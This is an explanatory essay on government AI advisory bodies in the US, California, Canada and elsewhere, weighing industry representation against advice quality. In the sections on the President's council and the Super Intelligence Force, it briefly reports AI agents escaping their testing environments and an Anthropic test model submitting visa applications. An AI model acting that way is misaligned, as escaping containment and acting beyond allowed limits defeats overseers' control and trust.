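# Industry-heavy advisory bodies and the quality of AI safety policy advice

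## What is an industry-heavy advisory body, and what would count as good advice?

An advisory body is a group that a government convenes to recommend policy, without power to make or enforce rules. Governments set up such bodies on subjects from childhood vaccines to fisheries because doctors and fishing crews know things that officials do not. In recent years they have also set them up for AI. Many of the people they most want to hear from work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or for the firms that fund and supply those developers. An advisory body is industry-heavy when people from these companies hold a large share of its seats.

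The people who know most about frontier models also gain or lose most from the rules on them. This difficulty arose in Washington in October 2026, when President Trump's new AI task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those that can do good or harm), and "model control and accountability". Four federal officials lead the task force. They have 120 days, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so their time runs out in mid-February 2027. Outside advisers, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, will write the risk report. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, according to the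 White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). Zuckerberg will thus help advise the government on how well companies like Meta control their models.

The government could ask its own staff instead, but it has few who could answer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the federal division that assesses new AI products as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. A developer has run the tests on its unreleased models and read its own incident logs, while officials mostly know what the developer tells them. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows relevant facts that the other does not.

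### From charter to reply

The steps of an advisory body's work are easiest to follow in the United States, where Congress wrote many of them into the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 federal advisory committees in fiscal year 2023 in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide from Congress's research service. The President, Congress or an agency creates the committee, and a charter sets out its mission and duties. The head of the agency usually then appoints the members, though sometimes the President does. For a committee inside an agency, a federal official calls the meetings, approves the agenda and must attend. Members hear evidence and deliberate, and they can hand detailed work to subcommittees. They can also gather facts and draft papers in private, because the open-meeting rules do not cover preparation.

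The committee's advice is not binding. Federal officials decide what to do with it, and most don't have to respond to the committee. But if a committee advises the President, he must tell Congress either what action he proposes on its public report or why he proposes none.

Officials can shape a council's advice before its members vote, by choosing what to ask. The October commission covers three areas of risk, which don't include jobs or privacy. A council could answer perfectly on all three and leave both out, and the officials who wrote the question would be responsible for the gap. People without a seat on the council may still be consulted. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, along with AI companies, among those the task force would approach. But a consumer group that officials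 consult, unlike a council member, has no say over the final wording.

An advisory body is easy to confuse with a regulator or a lobby. A regulator, unlike an advisory body, can write binding rules and punish those who break them. A lobby presses its own case, whether or not the government has asked to hear it. The same executive may both lobby and advise, but a seat on an advisory body brings an official invitation and a share in writing the advice. Companies also convene their own councils. The one that Anthropic (2025) announced, made up of former senators and senior security officials, advises Anthropic rather than the government.

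A self-regulatory organisation goes further than any of these councils because it is run by an industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under state supervision. American stockbrokers answer to one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, predicts that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, will give six leading AI companies implicit approval to form one of their own. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the brokers' organisation. If Nguyen is right, the same firms could both advise on safety standards and set them, in separate forums.

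### Spokespeople and individual experts

Two people from the same company can sit on a council in different roles, one as a representative and the other as an individual expert. Glynn (2005) explained the distinction to American ethics officials in *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments*. A representative speaks for a group with a stake in the matter, such as an industry, a union or an environmental movement, so someone who represents chip makers does the job properly by arguing for them. An individual expert owes the government his or her own best judgement. American agencies usually appoint such experts as "special government employees", temporary staff who serve at most 130 days a year and must disclose their finances and obey conflict-of-interest law. Agencies don't review representatives for conflicts of interest, which makes sense because representatives are appointed to present a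 view whose bias is already known.

It can be hard to tell a representative from an expert. Glynn's signs of a representative include authority to commit an outside group to a position, regular consultation with that group while the committee works, and access to its confidential information. A member largely chosen by outside groups is also more likely to be a representative. A member who is paid for the work is usually an expert, although many experts serve unpaid. The word "representative" in a statute is weak evidence, because Congress may only have meant "somebody from a university". Glynn wrote the memo after congressional auditors had raised concerns about appointments, and she warned agencies never to use the representative label to exempt a member from the ethics rules.

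Whether a member is labelled a company representative or an expert affects how others hear the advice. When a developer's representative calls a testing rule ruinous, listeners know that the developer is the one who would be ruined. When the same person says it as an expert, it sounds like a finding. Disclosure helps officials see the conflict of interest and sometimes deal with it, but a founder who discloses shares and keeps them has the same interest as before.

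### Counting the seats

One would think that anybody could at least count the industry members. Reporters who looked at the thirteen people on the President's council in March 2026 came back with different figures. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, called almost all of them current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* put twelve of the thirteen down as leading technology executives. R&D World counted seven heads or co-founders of technology companies, and listed two investors separately. None of them made a mistake. They drew the line around "industry" in different places, and the total moves a long way with the line:

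| Group | Members | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Zuckerberg (Meta), Brin (Google) | 2 |
| Chip makers | Huang (Nvidia), Su (AMD) | 4 |
| Sellers of servers and computing capacity | Dell (Dell), Ellison and Catz (Oracle) | 7 |
| Technology investors | Andreessen, Ehrsam | 9 |
| Other company founders and executives | DeWitte, Mumgaard, Friedberg | 12 |
| Academics | Martinis | 13 |

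Even these rows involve judgement. R&D World treats Fred Ehrsam as an investor, while Taylor lists him as co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange and head of a neurotechnology start-up. Jacob DeWitte runs a nuclear power company, and data centres need a lot of power, so one could call him a supplier too.

The line matters for a stricter term, "developer-dominated", which describes a body in which frontier developers, their investors and their suppliers hold most seats or control the agenda. If only chip makers count as suppliers, these groups hold five or six of the council's thirteen seats, short of a majority. If Oracle and Dell also count, the groups hold a clear majority. The second count seems better, because developers cannot train a model without servers to run the chips in, but anyone who calls a council "developer-dominated" should say which groups they counted.

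Academics are also hard to classify, because a professor may consult for a developer, hold its shares or depend on its grants. So are former employees. In September 2026 California's governor picked four experts to advise on oversight of frontier models. One of them, Jason Goldman, could be classified as industry, government or neither. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes him as an early product leader at Google and Twitter, the first White House chief digital officer and a board member of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which is not a developer.

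Counting industry seats also assumes that companies share a single interest. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an AI board that included the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon's cloud business, along with civil rights leaders. The Stack quoted the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as saying, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Her worry is fair for any restriction that would hit all four companies. But the department had kept social media companies off the board, including Meta, a prominent supplier of open models, which outsiders can download and run themselves. Meta therefore had no seat from which to defend open models, and on that question it was a rival of the companies that had seats.

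Finally, members do not always write the reports they sign. Subcommittees do most of the work of the President's council, according to Scientific American, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports. Staff might correct the members' slant or write to please them, and readers can't tell which from the list of members.

### Words for how governments deal with organised interests

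Political scientists have older terms for these arrangements. Under pluralism, interest groups form freely, stay independent of the state and compete for attention. If a town plans a new road, cyclists, shopkeepers and residents all write to the town council, and none has a reserved place in the decision. Under corporatism, the state makes policy with a few recognised organisations that speak for whole groups, usually employers and workers. The council would agree the road plan with one traders' association and one drivers' union, and expect each to persuade its members to accept it.

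Schmitter (1974) revived the study of corporatism by treating it as a distinctive, modern system of interest representation. Wiarda defines it as a system that integrates major groups into government, often giving each group a monopoly or placing it under state control. The word still has unpleasant historical associations. Dictatorships used such groups to pass orders down. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, distinguish this from post-war European corporatism, in which groups organised more voluntarily and won rights to take part in policymaking, provided they accepted the primacy of parliament.

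A tripartite body is a form of corporatism that divides seats among employers, workers and government. An example is a board on which shop owners, shop workers and officials together recommend a minimum wage. A council of technology executives is not tripartite, even when the government handpicks its members. Zuckerberg does not speak for all developers and cannot commit them to anything, and nobody on the President's council speaks for labour (unions) or civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as rights, consumer and community organisations).

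Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers policy away from the public interest and towards its own. If taxi owners persuade a city to issue no new licences, and fares and waiting times rise as a result, they have captured the licensing office. A policy that favours an industry is not capture if it also serves the public, or if the industry did not influence it.

A decision has legitimacy when people accept it as rightful, whether because of who took part, how they made it or what it achieved. A football team may accept a penalty against it because the referee is neutral, because he followed the rules, or because the replay shows he was right. Nguyen attributes the first kind of legitimacy to the stockbrokers' organisation because it has thousands of members and public-interest directors on its board. People can accept bad advice as rightful or reject good advice as rigged, so legitimacy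 needs to be measured separately from quality.

### Five tests of advice

Advice quality means how accurate, complete, candid about uncertainty, timely and usable a body's advice is, whatever one thinks of its conclusion.

The most obvious test of advice is accuracy. Its factual claims should be true, and ideally someone outside the body can check them. Completeness is harder to judge, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Nguyen expects that AI companies, if left to define safety themselves, would measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. Civil society groups would add leaks of personal information and harm to children. A report that covered only the companies' list could be entirely accurate and still leave a minister unaware of these other harms.

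Advice is candid about uncertainty if readers can tell what the members measured, what they inferred and what they guessed, and where they disagreed. A council that splits seven to six but presents its advice as a consensus is not being candid, even if the majority was right.

Advice is timely if it arrives before the decision and before the facts go stale, which can happen within a few months in AI. Timeliness can conflict with completeness, and a 120-day deadline will force some choices. Company insiders are not the only people who can advise quickly. The US National Academies, which convene independent scientists, recently ran a rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity (Kearney, 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*).

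Usable advice specifies what a particular official should do, using powers and money that the official has or could get. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). A list of events to report, with a deadline for each, would be much more useful to him than "Developers should be transparent."

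Influence is separate from all five. When a government adopts a recommendation, the body may have influenced it, or may only have recommended what ministers already wanted. A government can also ignore a careful report because following it would cost too much.

A recommendation that suits the industry can still be correct. Suppose a council advises against a compulsory test for new models, arguing that the test cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Developers would save money if the government agreed, but the council might be right. Researchers could check by running the test on models whose dangers they already understand and seeing whether it flags them. The developers' interest is a good reason to insist on that check, but it is not evidence of what the check will show. Advice that appears to cost the industry money needs checking too. An expensive licence for every new model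 would look like a sacrifice by the largest developers, but it might mainly hurt smaller rivals who could not afford it.

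## Which American bodies advise on frontier AI, and what have they produced?

The federal government has sought advice on frontier AI from two groups with many company executives. A board at the Department of Homeland Security published one framework before the next administration closed the board. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has not yet delivered the report on AI risk that the task force commissioned in October 2026. California asked a group of academics instead, and some of their advice became law.

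### The Homeland Security board

President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create its AI Safety and Security Board in October 2023. According to DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board would advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on how critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airlines, could use AI securely. That job is narrower than the board's name suggests, because the board was not asked to advise on when developers should withhold a model.

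Members could serve only as representatives, not as special government employees, so they were not bound by the conflict-of-interest rules for individual experts. That label suits Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was clearly not a neutral expert, better than Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, because it is unclear whom she represented. The Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the sensitivity of its subject. The board therefore had no duty under the Act to open its meetings or papers to the public, so it is hard for outsiders to trace who proposed or removed any line of its advice.

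SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the board's 22 founding members. Thirteen ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, and firms that mainly use AI, such as Delta Air Lines. Four members led civil society organisations, three were public officials, two came from Stanford and the Brookings Institution (a think tank), and none represented a union.

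SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* reported that "corporate executives dominate" the board, and by headcount they did. But AI developers, their investors and their suppliers did not have a majority. They held seven seats, or nine if IBM and Cisco count as suppliers of computing and network equipment.

At the first meeting, in May 2024, members said that companies had no common approach to deploying AI, that physical security had flaws, and that firms within an industry were reluctant to share information, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. The last point was candid, given how many of the members were chief executives. Mayorkas said the next day that members had described civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights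 as ‘Part and Parcel’*. The civil rights leaders on the board may well have persuaded the others of this, but Biden's order had already stressed civil rights, so the subject might have come up without them.

The department published its framework for AI in critical infrastructure that November. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the framework covers three dangers: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in designing or installing them. It divides responsibility for preventing these among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Under the framework, developers should test their models for bias and vulnerabilities, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Cloud providers should check the hardware and software in their supply chains, and operators should be open with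 the public about using AI to provide services.

The framework is fairly usable, because a manager at a water company can look up which tasks fall to the company. But every item is voluntary, and the wording gets softer where compliance might cost developers money. For example, developers should label AI-generated content "where technically feasible and commercially reasonable", and they will decide for themselves what is reasonable.

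Mayorkas presented the voluntary approach as an advantage, telling reporters that wide adoption of the framework by companies "could ward off precipitous regulation", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). This is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Companies would want an official to say it, but the administration may have preferred voluntary guidance before any executive joined the board. The framework also suggests that agencies use law and regulation to advance AI standards, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. A board that wanted to avoid regulation would probably have left that out, although the laws described in the framework would also "simplify compliance".

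By then the board had 23 members, and Mayorkas said that all of them supported the practices. Agreement between members as different as OpenAI and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights may mean that the text is sound, or that members took out whatever any of them disliked. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, praised the framework for stressing capability evaluations, security testing and secure internal systems. Anthropic had publicly committed to much of this in 2023, so the advice can't have required it to change much.

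In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker warned that companies selling closed models had an incentive to recommend against open ones and present this as safety advice. His worry was reasonable, but it seems not to have come true. The recommendations that Morrison Foerster and Biometric Update describe include none against open models.

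The board closed before it could follow up its advice. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees. Senator Gary Peters protested in a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) that listed the AI board among the department's active committees. DHS terminated the board and seven other bodies on 7 March through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice cites an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy and doesn't criticize the board's work, so the closure is not evidence that the advice was bad.

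Mayorkas had expected members to adopt the framework and push others to do the same. Two months later, the board no longer existed to check whether they had. Morrison Foerster thought the recommendations might become industry standard anyway, but testing that forecast would require a count of adopters.

It is also hard to know what the executives added. Mayorkas said industry had been "very, very helpful" in keeping the guidelines practical, but he chaired the board and was unlikely to say otherwise. Checking would require comparing drafts from before and after the companies commented, and the exemption meant the department did not have to release any.

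### The President's council

Trump restarted the President's council in early 2025 to advise him on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology" (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). David Sacks, one of two co-chairs, said its recommendations would help America win in AI. The White House announced the council's thirteen members in March 2026 with that goal, about seven months before the task force asked them to assess AI risk.

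Twelve of the thirteen are executives, founders or investors. The table compares the council with the Homeland Security board. It leaves out the officials who chair each body and counts sellers of servers, networks and computing capacity as suppliers.

| Members | Homeland Security board, 2024 | President's council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 3 | 2 |
| Their investors and suppliers | 6 | 7 |
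| Other companies | 4 | 3 |
| Academics and think tanks | 2 | 1 |
| Civil society | 4 | 0 |
| Public officials | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 13 |

Developers and their backers therefore held nine seats on each body (eight on the council, if Fred Ehrsam counts as a founder rather than an investor). They have a majority on the council, but on the 22-member board they needed support from an airline, a governor or a civil rights group to reach one.

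Earlier presidents chose a different mix of members. Taylor counted eight university scientists among the council's fifteen members in Trump's first term. The other seven came from companies, but only two were chief executives, and the rest ran research or technology. Taylor found a similar mix under every president from Clinton to Biden. When Biden named his council in 2021, the White House advertised its expertise in fields from astrophysics to social science.

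The change from research heads to chief executives could matter as much as the loss of professors. A developer's head of research is likely to have seen the results of safety tests and to know how staff ran them. A chief executive more often sees a summary, and has to answer to shareholders if new rules hurt the business. So the members probably know less about the technology than before and have more at stake in the outcome. There are exceptions, such as Sergey Brin, who is a computer scientist, and an executive can ask the company's researchers.

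Some of the most relevant companies have no seat on the council. Trump left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk, as Fortune (2026) noted, and nobody from Anthropic is on the list either. Yet the report must cover "model control", and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The council can ask both companies for a briefing, but their competitors Meta and Google each have a leader or founder on it. Despite its many industry members, the council lacks some of the inside knowledge that might justify the conflicts of interest they bring.

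More appointments could change this. The council can have up to 24 members, and in March the White House promised additions "in the near future". Its page on the council, dated 26 October 2026, still referred to "the first members". If all eleven empty seats went to people from outside industry, the executives and investors would make up half of the council.

The council has not yet delivered its risk report, so the evidence above concerns only who will write it. The membership is a reason to check the report for certain gaps, such as saying little about rules that would bind Meta and Google along with everyone else. Whether the report has these gaps will depend partly on how much of it the supporting staff write.

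### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The council's commission resulted from a deal between Trump and the companies. In late September 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord has no penalties or timeline, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

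The accord is a promise by companies rather than advice to a government, but three of its six signatories, Meta, Nvidia and Google, each have their chief executive or a founder on the council. If the council concluded that voluntary promises are enough to keep models under control, those members would have helped to assess their own companies' promise.

On 4 October, days after meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). (A new executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) This task force commissioned the council's report. It recommends what the federal government should do about AI and coordinates the government's dealings with the companies.

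The Super Intelligence Force is made up of government officials, and no company has a seat. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who heads research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Kupor, however, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by council member Marc Andreessen.

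So far the task force has produced a charter, a commission and some plans, including Michael's reporting system and a working group on the accord, which Clayton will run with the national cyber director. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan reported, from a White House account, that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

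The task force has no statutory authority or budget to back up its stern warning. If a company delays, the task force's leaders must use the powers they hold in their own agencies. Ferguson's are the most useful because his commission can demand documents, which gives the government a source of facts about OpenAI and Anthropic that does not depend on the council. That power could also discourage disclosure, because a company's lawyers may hesitate to volunteer an incident to a group that includes the head of an agency investigating the company.

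People who understand the models would still need to check even good advice from the council. The federal AI testing centre is the obvious place to do that. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the administration has asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Time is also short, because the council must finish its report early enough for the task force to use it before the February deadline. If the draft came late, officials would have little choice but to accept its facts or ignore them.

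On 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026) were still urging the task force to consider their proposal in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, so the task force's recommendations remained open.

### California's working group

California's group formed after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked three people to help the state design workable safeguards: Fei-Fei Li, who was already on the Homeland Security board; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Other scholars helped them write, and no one in the group represented a developer.

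The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June, so anyone can compare the draft with the final version. Companies could submit facts and objections without getting a vote on the text.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that the state protect whistleblowers. It also called for an incident reporting system and for outside testing, with legal protection for the researchers who do the testing. The report based part of its argument on the history of tobacco companies, which knew their products were harmful and kept this from the public. It argued for rules that would bring such knowledge out earlier.

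Much of this became law through SB 53, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In early 2025 the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the final report, Wiener added requirements for large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Newsom signed the bill that September. The timing suggests that the report had some influence, while no one can show the same for the Homeland Security framework. But Wiener had also written SB 1047 and already wanted rules like these, so the report may have given him political cover more than ideas. The law did not require independent testing, which developers might have found more intrusive.

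Critics have questioned how independent the authors were. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047. Li had also argued publicly against the bill. Chayes had spent more than two decades at Microsoft. The Homeland Security board's list gave only Li's Stanford post, so anyone counting "academics" would have missed her company there too.

Despite these ties, the group recommended disclosure and outside testing, which Andreessen Horowitz is unlikely to have wanted. If Li's interest had any effect, it was more likely on the question of whom the rules should cover. The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. Legislators set that figure, and there is a decent case for it, since a small company has fewer staff to handle the paperwork. But a model's danger does not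 depend on its maker's revenue, and a professor without a start-up might have pressed that point harder.

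## What did AI advisory bodies in Canada, Europe and the United Nations recommend?

In October 2025, Canada's government put the same 26 questions to a chosen task force and to the public, so the two groups' answers can be compared in a way the American bodies don't allow. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, wanted help with a new national strategy. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), later published both sets of answers and its own summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). The 28 members of the task force wrote 32 reports, and more than 11,300 people and organisations sent in about 64,600 answers.

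### Canada's task force and the public

Half of the task force worked for companies, an investment firm or business groups, going by the list in ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. Eight members came from universities, one of them a law student. The other six came from a start-up programme, a think tank, two non-profits, a First Nations technology council and a union. The task force was therefore industry-heavy, but far from dominated by AI developers. One member, Joelle Pineau, worked for Cohere, a Toronto company that trains large language models. Including investors and suppliers of computing brings the count to about five.

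The Canadian members each wrote separately on one of eight themes and did not have to agree on a joint text. They could therefore publish conflicting views, unlike the Homeland Security board, which had to settle its disagreements before it published anything.

Two newsrooms reviewed the original reports. Hemmadi (2026) focused on regulation in *Canada’s AI task force is split*, and a BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. The table draws on both articles and on the government's summary.

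| Subject | What the public stressed | What the task force stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Independent audits, certification based on risk, penalties, strict liability | No agreement: proposals ran from no new rules to new regulators |
| Labour | Fear of job losses; AI should support workers, not replace them | Training and AI literacy, with some help for displaced workers |
| Adoption | Practical uses in health care, farming and public services, but no rush | Faster purchasing, with the government as an early customer |
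| Infrastructure | Canadian-controlled computing that uses less energy and water | Canadian-controlled computing, with quicker permits and private partners |

Task force members and public respondents were closest on infrastructure, where both wanted Canada to depend less on foreign companies. They had similar goals for AI adoption but differed on how fast to pursue them. Task force members tended to see delay as the main danger, while many public respondents warned of an AI bubble and of using generative AI before it was ready.

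Members of the task force disagreed about safety. Hemmadi found that industry members favoured light regulation, while academics wanted the government to legislate. Daniel Debow, who chairs the policy group Build Canada, advised against new regulations that could slow adoption. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology companies, thought it was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate uses that had not emerged. Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, proposed a Digital Safety Commission that could audit algorithms and penalise companies. Doyin Adeyemi, the law student, wanted to ban some uses, such as real-time biometric surveillance.

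Members' employers only roughly predicted their views, though. Cari Covent, a technology executive whom BetaKit lists under Microsoft, asked for a national system to track and investigate AI accidents. David Naylor, a former university president, advised against creating new agencies for AI. Owen (2026), in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, argued that Canada could begin without a general AI law by reviving and amending its bills on privacy and online harms.

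Pineau also preferred to work through existing laws. She proposed starting with a list of observable, measurable AI risks that cause material harm. Such a list would be easier to check than a vague duty to be safe. But it might have left out risks that nobody had yet measured well, such as humans losing control of AI agents, and a developer's knowledge would be most useful on those risks.

Some members gave advice that could benefit their own firms. Patrick Pichette, a partner at the investment firm Inovia Capital, recommended that Canada declare and support national AI champions such as Cohere, in which Inovia had invested. Ian Rae, who runs the cloud company Aptum, wanted a law making foreign cloud companies hand operating authority over critical services to a Canadian entity. Both ideas may be good for Canada. Readers of the original reports can see who made these recommendations and weigh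 them accordingly, but the government's summary attributes ideas to "several reports" or "many experts", without showing who proposed them or what interest they had.

On labour, the government's questions mattered as much as the task force's membership. The government's 26 questions covered skills but not job losses. The public still raised job losses in answers about adoption, safety and education. ISED's account of the task force reports omits job losses, even though Alex LaPlante of the Royal Bank of Canada had proposed a fund for workers displaced by AI. ISED's shorter web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, merges the answers from the public and the task force into one list of themes. The list includes the demand that AI should not replace workers, but readers can't tell that this demand came from the public.

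The only member from a union, Sarah Ryan, a researcher at the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), sat in the group on education and skills, so the proposals BetaKit highlighted from her report concern training. At a federal meeting in 2026, where CUPE could choose its own subjects, it asked for transparency, consultation and legal protections for workers. Ryan might have written about those subjects in 2025 if the government had put her in the adoption group.

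### How reliable is the comparison?

The public consultation drew on people who chose to respond, not a representative sample. On average they answered fewer than six of the 26 questions, so the people who wrote about safety may differ from those who wrote about data centres. Of the 1,860 who named their sector, 35% worked in technology and 15% in arts and entertainment, where many object to AI companies using their work. ISED's summary does not include the number of respondents who held each view.

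Still, opinion polls also show public caution about AI. Owen cites one in which 85% of Canadians wanted government oversight of AI, and another in which only 32% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Self-selection may have exaggerated the public's caution, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

The questions, however, favoured industry. Seven were about commercialising AI or scaling up Canadian companies, and three were about safety and trust. One asked what support would make Canada's AI champions "own the podium", which assumes that the government should support national champions. Respondents who doubted this had to say so in answer to a different question.

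ISED then sorted the answers with AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and people reviewed the results at several stages. The department reports that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. If the true figure was 90%, the system misclassified about 6,500 answers. Errors on that scale could hide a theme that only fifty people raised, though they would barely affect one that thousands raised. All four companies had a stake in the strategy. Nothing suggests that their models biased the results, and researchers can check because ISED published the data.

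The bigger problem arose when officials wrote up the sorted material. The law professor Michael Geist gave the 32 reports to two commercial AI tools and compared the results with the government's summary. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), he concluded that the government had softened the experts' disagreements, above all on regulation. ChatGPT's version, *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026), identifies the role and timing of regulation as the main disagreement, whereas ISED reported a "general consensus" that trust depends on things like certification standards and audits. One AI summary can't prove another wrong, but Hemmadi's reading of the original memos supports Geist's conclusion.

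The summary weakened the public's answers too. Respondents had asked for strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for breaking the rules. Scassa, who also teaches law, noted in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that by the end of the summary these requests had mostly shrunk to "regulatory clarity" and softer tools. She called this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably already heading. But she credited ISED with publishing the raw data immediately, without which nobody could have caught the change.

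The task force's advice was more candid than the government's summary of it. Geist had expected little from the group, which he thought left out too many perspectives, but he concluded that its members had taken the job seriously. A minister who read only the summary would have missed the disagreement over regulation, and the industry members were not to blame for that.

The strategy, AI for All, came out in June 2026. ISED's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* describes it as informed by the consultation. But according to Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), the government planned no AI-specific regulation and would rely on updated privacy rules. That is closer to what Debow and Pineau wanted than to what the public asked for. It is weak evidence that Debow and Pineau persuaded anyone, because Solomon had said in mid-2025, before he appointed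 them, that Canada would not "over-index" on AI regulation.

### The groups that refused to take part

Many civil society groups rejected the process in an open letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025). They asked ministers to extend the deadline to February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey. They complained that the questions were leading and that nobody on the task force represented human rights or civil liberties groups. They also suspected that the government had already made up its mind and was consulting for show, so they declined to answer. According to Hemmadi, the first signatories included the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association and staff of Citizen Lab, which tracks surveillance.

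The complaint about time was fair. Task force members were due to report soon after the consultation closed, but their reports did not come out until February. The public's deadline stayed at 31 October. A lobby group with paid staff can respond within a month far more easily than a small charity.

The complaint about membership had already had some effect. Scassa observed in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy* that none of the task force's original 26 members was an expert in labour and only three would work on safety and trust. After a large group of Black scholars protested that the task force had no Black member, the government hurriedly added a law student, Adeyemi. Adeyemi later proposed something the original members might never have suggested, an AI equity commission that would include members of racialised communities and have the power to audit AI systems.

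The boycott also disadvantaged the groups that joined it, because it removed some of the strongest critics from the data that ISED was about to summarise. Some of these critics launched a rival "People's Consultation". Other non-governmental organisations sent ISED papers calling for independent audits and for research that includes union and Indigenous perspectives.

### Canada's National Council

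In October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney created a smaller and more senior body, the National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Its 13 members advise on developing the strategy, including how to speed up adoption, foster national champions and make AI safer, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Carney will play an "active role" in setting its agenda (The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take ‘active role’* (2026)). This gives the members much more direct access to the top of government than the task force had.

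BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* (2026) gives the council members' affiliations. Two are known for work on AI safety: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the safety non-profit LawZero, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Four come from finance, including Jordan Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures and John Graham, who runs the national pension fund's investments. Sanja Fidler, who used to lead an Nvidia lab, has an AI start-up, and Michelle Zatlyn co-founded the internet company Cloudflare. The others are a senator, a former national security adviser, a McKinsey adviser, the head of the research institute Mila, and Pichette, who now runs the government's digital transformation agency.

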